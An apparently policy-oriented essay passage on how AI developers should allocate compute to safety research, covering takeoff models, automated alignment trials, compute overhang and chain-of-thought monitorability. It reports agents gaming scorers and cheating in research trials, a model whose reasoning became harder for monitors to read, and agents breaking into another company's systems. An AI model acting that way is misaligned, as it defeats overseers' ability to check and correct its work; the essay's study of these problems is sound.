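These arguments show how someone might enforce a minimum, but not how much it would improve safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate this for the takeoff period, when automated AI research takes systems from fully automating coding to surpassing top human experts. In the baseline case, one company puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. At that split, which Gan calls full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months.

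Write *F* for capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the fraction that goes to capability research. The term φ(F), which rises tenfold over the takeoff period, represents AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. The square root means that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research.

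It would be natural to guess that halving capability research doubles the time it takes, adding 18 months. In this model it adds 4.1. Because of the square root, a company that halves its research share still works at about 71 per cent of its former speed. With a fixed stock of chips, that would delay the end by 7.5 months. But the stock is growing, so a company that is running late reaches each stage with more chips than it would have had on time. For a constant research share *x*, in per cent, the finishing month *T* satisfies

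2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

With *x* at 50 the right-hand side is 2.83 and *T* is 18. With *x* at 25 it is 3.59, and *T* is 22.1.

Putting the proposed 5 per cent into this formula gives a takeoff period of about 33 months, so cutting capability research by nine-tenths delays the end of the takeoff by about 15 months. After 20 months of doubling, 5 per cent of the stock is as much compute as 50 per cent was at the beginning. A fixed percentage therefore allows more and more compute, and a law meant to hold development back for several years would have to keep lowering the percentage.

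Most of the extra time would also come early, when it is less useful. By the same equations, about 14 of the 15 added months fall in the first half of the capability scale. The second half would take about 4 months, compared with about 3 at full speed. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of its own proposal, using a different model. It says a constant share gains most of its time at low capability levels, when the time is least valuable.

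### What safety research does to danger

Safety research in the model adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/5)]

where *s* is the safety share in per cent and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning that happens at a 5 per cent share needs no dedicated compute, for example what a company learns by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

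Knowledge reduces the hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The equation is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It adds up with each increase in capability, however long that takes. The last factor shrinks both dangers as knowledge grows, halving them with each 0.69 added to *S*. Halving the danger takes about eight months at a 5 per cent safety share and about five months at 25 per cent.

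The hazard added up over the takeoff period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 per cent at full speed.

Slowing down therefore has two opposite effects. Knowledge has more time to build up before each dangerous level arrives, but the company also spends longer operating systems at each level. In the baseline, the first effect is larger. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, though, taking a little compute from capability research would add more danger through longer exposure than the extra learning time would remove.

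Putting the 70/25/5 split into these equations gives a catastrophe probability of about 12 per cent, down from 75. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent used for safety would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5 per cent into capability research. With that spillover, the probability is about 19 per cent and the delay falls from 15 months to about 10. The group also estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if US development stopped, so without spillover the delay from a constant split would exceed the American lead.

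### Who gives up the compute?

The 70/25/5 split takes compute away from capability research and gives customers more than they had before. Gan asks whether this is the way to provide safety with the smallest loss of services to customers. The value of a service depends on the quality of the model and on the square root of the compute behind it. A regulator is willing to let customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during an 18-month takeoff. If all of that loss comes from giving customers fewer chips, their share of compute falls from 45 to about 35 per cent and the safety share rises from 5 to about 15 per cent.

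Taking the chips from customers does not change when capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research cuts about 25 per cent more hazard for each unit of compute moved, because it delays capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to develop. But customers then wait longer for better models. The delay also postpones the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the compute. If customers can use those chips immediately, they miss out on a large increase in service for each month of delay.

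In the baseline, taking a little more compute from customers during the takeoff period removes as much hazard per unit of lost service as taking it from capability research if customers can use 63.5 per cent of compute after that period. If they could use 95 per cent by then, taking it from customers would remove about a third more hazard per unit of lost service. If they could still use only 45 per cent, taking it from research would remove more, by about the same margin.

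So the baseline result, that the safety share should come from customers' compute when they can use the freed chips, conflicts with the 70/25/5 proposal. It also holds up worst of Gan's results when the assumptions change. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute instead of 50, the safety share should come from research, however many chips customers could use later. If research starts with less than 42 per cent, the safety share should come from customers even if they could use no more chips. Changing the assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value moves the break-even point from 63.5 per cent to either 42.9 per cent or 239.9 per cent, which no customer share can reach. Published estimates of how demand for AI responds to price, all short-run, point towards 239.9 per cent or far beyond it.

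The fewer chips customers have left, the more they lose with each further chip taken away. A regulator willing to sacrifice more than about 30 per cent of services during the takeoff period should therefore also start cutting capability research, even in the case most favourable to research.

Gan compares these thresholds with Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be lower than 64 per cent. Taken at face value, it implies that extra safety compute should come out of capability research, as it would under the 70/25/5 proposal. The argument for taking it from the compute that serves customers assumes a kind of company that Anthropic seems to resemble less and less.

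### Spending early

A law that sets a single percentage also does not account for timing. If the company in Gan's model holds its safety share constant at about 15 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. If it can vary the share, with the same loss of service to customers, the probability falls to 51 per cent. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and cuts the share in stages until it is back at 5 per cent halfway up the capability scale.

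| How the developer divides its compute | Catastrophe probability if full speed carries 75% | If full speed carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% for safety throughout | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| About 15% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Over a third for safety at first, falling to 5%, taken from customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Spending compute on safety early protects more because knowledge gained in the first month lowers the danger in every later month, while knowledge gained in the last month protects almost nothing. It also takes less from customers, since a tenth of the compute stock at the start is far fewer chips than a tenth at the end, and each chip is running a weaker model. The early period is long, because capability at full speed reaches its halfway point only after about 15 of the 18 months. The company therefore spends more than the minimum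 on safety for most of the takeoff period and returns the chips to customers near the end.

That sounds like the wrong time to cut back. The AI Futures Project wants to slow development mainly at the end, partly because the danger is greatest then and partly because more capable AI systems could do much more of the safety research. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't make safety research more productive. This disagreement affects both when to spend safety compute and when to slow down, although these are separate decisions.

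Gan shows that safety productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period before the best plan could shift safety compute towards the end relative to customer compute. If AI helped safety research as much as it helps capability research, safety productivity would rise tenfold. That exceeds the minimum but might still not be enough, because the remaining danger also shrinks as the end approaches. The case for late spending is also stronger if knowledge about weak models protects poorly against strong ones. Safety researchers disagree about whether it does, and the equations cannot settle the question.

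A legislator convinced by the argument for early spending would set a minimum share that starts high and falls at agreed capability milestones. The AI Futures Project would have the government start at 5 per cent and raise the share over time. The two plans can be combined if the 5 per cent trial happens before the takeoff period begins. If the government waits until AI has automated coding to test the publication rules at 5 per cent, it will be learning how to run the scheme during the months when safety compute is most useful.

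### Choosing a share before anyone knows the method

Reserving compute keeps an option open only if the reserve suits whatever safety method turns out to work. Gan tests this by having the regulator commit to one constant split of compute before learning which of 13 possible technologies it faces. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline. In others, old knowledge protects less well against new models, bigger computers make safety research faster, or danger continues after the takeoff period. The regulator picks the split with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the split it would have chosen had it known the technology.

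In the ten technologies where safety compute does nothing for capabilities, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points, or 1.13 points when the other assumptions are changed. This is partly because, without spillover, customers lose the same amount and development is delayed equally under a given split, whatever the safety technology. The regulator therefore knows in advance which splits are acceptable. The low regret also depends on a numerical finding that nearly the same split is best for all ten technologies. That finding applies only to constant splits and to the technologies on the list.

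This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reserve compute before researchers have agreed what to do with it, but even the best available split can leave the risk very high. When safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the chosen split has zero regret, meaning that no other split of the same budget would have done better, yet it lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, makes the general point that rules fixing compute shares determine when each capability arrives and let the risk vary, whereas a limit on monthly risk fixes the risk and lets the arrival dates vary.

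The regulator loses most by committing early when safety research also advances capabilities. In Gan's spillover cases, every five chips used for safety research advance capabilities as much as one chip used for capability research. This happens to match the AI Futures Project's guess that 25 per cent for safety would act like an extra 5 per cent for capabilities. The regulator's regret then reaches 5.9 points at the baseline budget, and between 7.2 and 10.7 points under the other assumptions tested. Most of this regret comes from safety work that the regulator would have required had it known about the spillover. Because that work also speeds up development, customers lose less from it than the regulator feared.

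Finding out in advance whether spillover exists would remove the whole 5.9 points, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would remove none of them. Gan assumes that such knowledge is free and perfect, so these figures don't measure what a real study would be worth. They are still another reason to run the 5 per cent trial. If companies publish everything they do with the safety compute, outsiders can see how much of it makes models more powerful, and the government can set the later minimum accordingly.

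### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project introduced the 75 per cent figure "for the sake of example", not as an estimate from data. The 18 months comes from the same passage. The project said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of controlling AI. Gan treats 75 per cent as the top of a range and repeats the analysis at 25 per cent, where the early-spending plan lowers the probability to about 14 per cent. From a starting probability of 5 per cent, the plan lowers it to 2.6 per cent. The break-even point stays at 63.5 per cent because changing the starting probability scales every danger in the model by the same factor.

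The assumption about learning matters more. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, but it was given for a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk, not for a pause. Under Gan's assumption, early spending would leave the probability at 51 per cent, but that would rise to 58 per cent if the pause cut the probability only to 50, and fall to 43 if the pause cut it to 30. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed that today's models have made such research much more productive. That may well be true, but without a measurement a regulator cannot use it in a calculation.

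The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because AI systems that are beyond human level but still under control can help make their successors safe. If the danger instead persists at its final level and fades only as knowledge grows, the constant split in the commitment exercise leaves a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe. Neither this figure nor the 51 per cent figure is a forecast. The results also depend on the length of the takeoff period. If it lasts 36 months and the danger at full speed stays at 75 per cent, early spending can reduce the risk to 25 per cent.

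The findings that survive these changes are mostly advice about how to divide compute. Using more safety compute early beats a constant share by between half a point and 8.5 points under every set of danger assumptions tested, provided safety productivity stays flat. Committing early still sacrifices little unless there is spillover. The conclusion about who should give up compute holds for takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months and for different patterns of danger, but it reverses with plausible changes in how much compute goes to research or in how customers value the service.

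The analysis so far assumes a single company that obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. In the companion paper on racing, Gan models three companies that choose how much compute to use for capability research. Each gains from finishing early and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Requiring all of them to use 25 per cent of their compute for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent by stretching the takeoff period to 69 months. That is far longer than the American lead would last if China did not slow down as well.

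A safety minimum alone leaves companies free to race with the rest of their chips. In the 70/25/5 proposal, the inference minimum prevents this by holding every company's capability research to 5 per cent. A government that adopted the safety minimum but dropped the inference minimum because companies objected would lose most of the protection.

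## Can compute be saved for later?

A developer that leaves a thousand chips idle in January can't use those hours in February. It still has the chips, but newer ones do more work per hour, and nobody knows exactly how fast the older ones lose value. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* describes a $917 million loan that the cloud company Lambda raised against chips whose residual value nobody could independently price. Old chips can even rise in price for a while. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had gone up 40 per cent by April 2026 as demand surged.

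The products of compute, such as datasets, trained models and research findings, can be saved for later. A developer can therefore use its chips to produce safety knowledge now, or use them for something else and try to secure a claim on chips for safety work later. The better choice depends on how reliable that claim is and how much more an hour of chip time will do for safety later than it would now.

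### Claims on future chips

A claim on future compute can be a contract with a company that rents out chips, a line in a budget, or a right to take machines over from other work. If a safety team's budget is in dollars and rents rise by 40 per cent, the team gets 29 per cent fewer chip-hours. A budget set in chip-hours avoids that problem.

Financial markets are beginning to offer some protection against rising chip rents. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced plans to launch two futures contracts on 5 October 2026, pending regulatory review. Each would represent a month's rent of an H100 or of the newer B200. If rents rose, a team holding a contract would receive cash and could still afford its chip hours. It would still have to find chips to rent, which in a shortage may be harder than paying for them. Markets Media describes a scheme to let customers of another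 exchange convert their contracts into chip time. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the US regulator was still asking in August 2026 whether compute, as people now buy and sell it, can support exchange-traded contracts.

One obstacle is that H100 hours differ in how the chip connects to others, where it is, and whether the renter has reserved it. The differences are larger still for safety researchers inside an AI company, who often need machines that run the company's unreleased models. The company won't want to copy those models onto someone else's hardware, so these researchers need their employer to commit compute to them, while outside researchers can manage with a claim to compute on the market.

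### Idle machines or interrupted work

The crudest way to honour such a claim is to leave machines idle until the safety team needs them. A cheaper way is to run other work on them and interrupt it when the safety team needs the machines. Rental prices give a rough idea of the difference in cost. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* lists a machine with eight H100s at $49.24 an hour. CloudZero lists the same machine at $19.71 an hour on "spot" terms, which let CoreWeave take it back at short notice.

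Suppose a developer has 100 of these machines and could otherwise rent them all out year-round at full price. Its safety team will need all of them for a tenth of the hours, at unpredictable times.

| What the machines do the rest of the time | Income given up in a year | Part of it that buys only readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $43.1 million | $38.8 million |
| Serve outside customers at the spot price | $27.6 million | $23.3 million |
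| Do work worth the full price that can stop and restart without loss | $4.3 million | $0 |

The bottom row is optimistic, but some of a developer's own work comes close to it. Engineers save the state of a long training run at intervals, so they can stop it and resume from the last save. Work that generates training data can usually wait too, but a live service for paying customers can't.

The list prices also overstate the cost of the middle row. CloudZero notes that large customers negotiate discounts of up to 60 per cent, which can bring the ordinary price down to about the spot price. A developer who would otherwise lease out the compute long-term at a 60 per cent discount would lose almost nothing by selling interruptible time instead.

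The right to interrupt other computing jobs costs much less than keeping machines idle, but it only works if someone honours it. OpenAI's Superalignment team could ask for extra chips but had no right to them. Interrupting is easier when the danger appears in a training run, because stopping the run frees the chips that researchers need to investigate it. If the danger appears in a product, freeing those chips means cutting off customers.

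### Why a developer might wait

The main argument for using the claim late is that AI systems may do far more safety research with the same chips in a year's time. Let *p* be the chance that the company honours the claim, *g* the amount of safety research an hour of chip time produces later relative to now, and *v* the value of a finding later relative to the same finding now. Waiting is better if

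p × g × v > 1

*v* is usually below 1 because a later finding provides protection for fewer months, although it can be higher if the finding concerns a kind of model that doesn't exist yet. If there is an even chance that the claim on compute will still be honored, and findings are worth half as much when they arrive, safety research has to become more than four times as productive for waiting to be the better choice.

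That requirement may be easy to meet. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. If safety research improved at anything like that rate, waiting would still be the better choice even if *p* and *v* were quite low. But speeding up code is among the easiest kinds of research to score, and it helps capability research at least as much as safety research.

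The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down mainly at the end of a takeoff period, partly because it has the same expectation. It also distinguishes the compute researchers need in advance to do the science from the compute a developer needs while its systems run, for example to monitor them. A developer can't spend the monitoring compute early because the systems to be monitored aren't running yet.

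### Two trials of automated safety research

Anthropic has published two trials that bear on *g*. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, with mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from them. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

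(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher got 60 per cent of answers right and a properly trained student got 80 per cent, a student that recovered 23 per cent of the gap would score 64.6 per cent, and one that recovered 97 per cent would score 79.4 per cent.

In the trial, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23 per cent. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97 per cent in five more days. Each agent started from a different research direction, and they shared their findings on a forum. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

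The comparison makes the agents look better than they are. The two people were tuning other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them abused this in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They changed one answer at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label, or they tried many random starting points and kept the ones that happened to score well.

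After some tuning, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another method worked on mathematics but not on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly.

The August trial was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, lying under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored each result, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

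A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. Scores were combined over three to five tests, and a method had to improve the model on every test to get a total above zero. Chen and colleagues excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. An AI monitor read the code in advance and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

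Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though their result is the best of about 150 noisy attempts and so partly reflects luck. On deception, Anthropic reports 85 per cent for the agents and an average of 20 per cent for the human proposals, but it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

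A developer that waits would be relying on a weaker model to make a stronger one safe, and a smaller experiment in the same study is closer to that situation. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The same audit guided the search and graded the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that audit.

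Each of these tasks came with a score, but the failures people fear most from very capable systems are ones nobody has a test for, or ones a model hides when it is tested. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't check whether the improvements persist after further training on other tasks.

The trials also don't measure *g*, because they used different models on different problems. Their costs aren't comparable either, since the April figure of $22 per agent-hour includes compute for training, while the August figure of $4 covers only running the agents. The trials do show that agents can already do some safety research cheaply. The whole April trial cost about 0.005 per cent of the roughly $360 million that Anthropic may be spending on compute for safety research every six months. These results are at least as much a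 reason to start using agents now as to wait for better ones.

### Why waiting can fail

The agents in the August trial relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, 98 per cent of their methods built on a technique that researchers published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results are only tentative evidence that early research makes later automated research more productive. If so, a developer that does nothing while it waits for a high *g* may lower the *g* it eventually gets.

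The agents also needed tests to measure their success. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas and trying them out to designing good measures of success. Chen and colleagues used a test only after validating it extensively, and found that agents that trained against a single test produced methods that didn't generalise. People can design and validate tests now with fairly little compute. If they wait until the takeoff period, the most capable research agents yet will lack reliable measures to optimise.

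Some research also takes time that more chips can't shorten. The August agents made about 30 attempts each in at most two days, learning from one to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may only appear when a model has been working for days. If each attempt took five days, 30 attempts in a row would take 150 days. More chips would allow more attempts in parallel, but each attempt that builds on the previous one would still have to wait for it to finish. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

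Checking the agents' work will probably get harder too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method and hoping for a better score by luck. They note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But Anthropic warns that future models may not. An AI system that can do ten times as much safety research can presumably also fake it more convincingly, so people need ways to check the research before they depend on it.

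A company could keep every chip it promised for 2027 but have nobody left who knows how to use them, because researchers who can't run experiments tend to go where they can. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted only ten months of its planned four years.

Gan's result favours early spending, but it assumes that *g* stays at 1, so the question remains open. Even so, the work that most needs a head start (designing tests, learning to check automated research, keeping a team together) uses less compute than the large automated searches that might follow, so a developer can do this work now and reserve later chips for the searches. It gives up little by doing both, whereas a developer that postpones everything risks not having the tests, checks and people when it needs them.

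### When a limit ends

Chips that a government or company keeps away from capability research today could be used for safety later, but the worry about overhang is that they could go straight back to capability research.

AI progress depends on chips and on methods for using them well. A limit might hold the most capable models at a certain level while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the limit ends, developers resume from that level with far more of both, so progress is faster than it would have been. This happens even if the limit doesn't cause anyone to build extra chips, because without it AI systems would have passed through the next levels earlier, when there were fewer chips.

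The longer the limit lasts, the faster capability research runs afterward. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the stock of compute quadruples during a year's pause, and capability research then runs about twice as fast. The AI Futures Project worries less about overhang if the United States slows down alone, because the American lead over China limits how long that slowdown could last. An international agreement could last much longer.

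Axios' *First look* reports that the project's own proposal for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have the United States and China lead a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Progress in methods would pause from about 2030, but the stock of chips would keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if the agreement broke down. Compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times as fast. The last column below uses the square root from Gan's model instead.

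| Agreement ends in | Growth in compute since 2030 | A one-year explosion now takes (AI Futures Project's estimate) | The same with Gan's square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

Even under the milder assumption, people would have very little time to study each new system before the next one arrived. The agreement would have added years of preparation at the start but lost most of the time late in takeoff, which is more valuable.

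Unused methods would accumulate too. Under *AI 2040*, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training. That should leave fewer unused methods available, but it would require policing research.

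The harm from the overhang depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought observes that if an intelligence explosion was 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster hardly matters. But if the risk was 10 per cent because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, the accumulated chips could cause a fast explosion that would otherwise never have happened.

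*AI 2040* describes a drastic remedy called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, and each country's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. Countries would also keep some chips in cold storage, out of reach of this threat, which is about as close as anyone has come to saving compute for later.

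Forethought doubts that the threat would work, mainly because the country carrying it out would lose so much. If the United States broke the agreement, China could enforce it only by accepting the loss of its own data centres, and eventually of most of its automated industry. Meanwhile, the Americans might already have copied their new models elsewhere, and if China hesitated for even a few days, it could be too late. Forethought's possible fix is to hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which shows how little it trusts governments to carry out the threat.

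Forethought leans instead towards limiting the number of chips and letting methods improve slowly, because this preserves option value. If the world starts with few chips, it can add more if that turns out to be safer, but cutting back from many would mean persuading people to destroy hugely valuable data centres and factories. Forethought isn't sure this is right, because making models larger is probably safer than making them cleverer in ways that people can't read.

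Under the 70/25/5 split, most of the compute taken from capability research would serve paying customers instead of sitting idle. This avoids waste but doesn't remove the overhang, since the company can take the chips back. If a company raised capability research from 5 per cent of its compute to 50, that research would have ten times as much compute without the company buying any new chips, and would go three to five times as fast. Contracts and the loss of revenue would slow the switch somewhat. But that revenue also pays for new chips, so the company's stock of chips may grow faster if it uses them to serve customers than if it leaves them idle.

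A government can make the jump more gradual by ending a limit in stages. If it doubled the share of compute allowed for capability research every six months, going from 5 to 50 per cent would take about 20 months, and each doubling would speed up research by roughly 40 to 60 per cent before counting any new chips. Safety researchers could study the models at each stage, and the government could stop raising the share if they found a problem. This only works while the government can still enforce the stages, so it would not help if an international agreement collapsed overnight, which is the case behind the 14 hours in the table.

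## Which ways of building AI keep safety methods usable?

Studying a model at each stage of a slowdown helps only if people can learn something from it, which depends partly on how the developer built the model. A developer that runs short of chips can buy more, but it may have to train a new model from scratch to replace one whose reasoning nobody can read or one that knows how to make a virus more dangerous.

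Developers can avoid some of these losses by keeping a model's reasoning readable, leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data, and waiting before they let a new model help build the next one. All of these require giving up some performance or speed, and a rival can ignore them.

### Why written reasoning can inform an overseer

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, explains why the reasoning a model writes before it answers often has value as evidence. A model that learns to give agreeable answers might learn to write agreeable reasoning too, which could make the reasoning worthless as evidence. But in trial-and-error training, developers can reward the final answer and ignore the reasoning. The reasoning then has to help the model reach the answer but doesn't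 have to look good to anyone, so it may include things that training teaches the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

Another reason is that nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or part of a word) up through a stack of layers that each do a fixed amount of calculation. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. The written text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of steps has to pass through it. People may not be able to understand this text, but models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way.

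A model needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, and often does so out of habit on easy ones. Korbak and colleagues consider this reasoning more reliable for monitoring when the model needs it to complete the task. They warn that a harmful act that takes little thought may not show up in the written reasoning, and that innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove a model is safe. Still, people reading models' reasoning have caught them exploiting flaws in their training tasks, sabotaging work and obeying malicious instructions from a website.

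Safety methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning could stop working if the developer trains on that reasoning. If training penalises suspicious passages, the model learns to write passages that score well, and the text may no longer reflect how the model decides. Even showing the reasoning to the people who rate the answers could have some of this effect. A developer could also adopt a design that carries long reasoning forward as internal numbers, so that the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

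Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. If the measure falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. They think a small loss of readability could be justified if correcting the reasoning directly made a model much safer, so they don't want developers to promise unconditionally to leave it alone.

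### What happened to readability in 2026

OpenAI's stated practice is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during trial-and-error training, but the company has broken this practice by accident. According to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, which reposts a company announcement, automated graders saw the reasoning in some training runs, which affected models that OpenAI then released. The company fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence of damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis.

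In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold. Astra also had much more control over what its written reasoning contained, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy. Earlier research at OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to exert such control. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a score for this ability rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

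OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture don't explain the greater control. Both the control and the ability to work without written reasoning grew during trial-and-error training. If OpenAI is right, a developer can follow both restraints and still lose readability as its models become more capable. OpenAI hopes to find out whether it can reverse the change in future training runs, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will succeed.

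OpenAI released Astra anyway because it seemed to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model's reasoning reveals less, although OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are visible without the reasoning. Subtler failures are harder to recognise. For example, if a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying.

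Reasoning records also help investigators after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, led one of the investigations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, he said that a lack of reasoning records "would have greatly undermined" the investigation. A developer can't recover reasoning that a model never wrote down, even if it trains a more readable model later.

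Gizmodo also notes that OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" but didn't say how it would define that limit. Adner and Levinthal's advice about stopping criteria applies here. Unless OpenAI names a measurement and someone who must act on it, each new model can be a little less readable than the last without anyone having to decide that OpenAI has reached the limit.

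### What a readable design costs

Two days before Astra's release, a news report said that OpenAI had built part of it as a looped transformer. In this design, the output of a block of layers goes back through the same block several times before the model writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*). The model can therefore do more reasoning between written tokens.

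OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. In the post's view, 32 layers used twice are not inherently harder to monitor than 64 layers used once. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that making a model larger also hides more of its calculation.

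The number of loops is easy to change, though. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture* quotes Greenblatt, who worries that it is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could turn up. One experimental model was trained with up to 32 loops and later used 64. A developer that adopts looping can therefore keep its model's reasoning readable for now while making that readability much easier to give up later.

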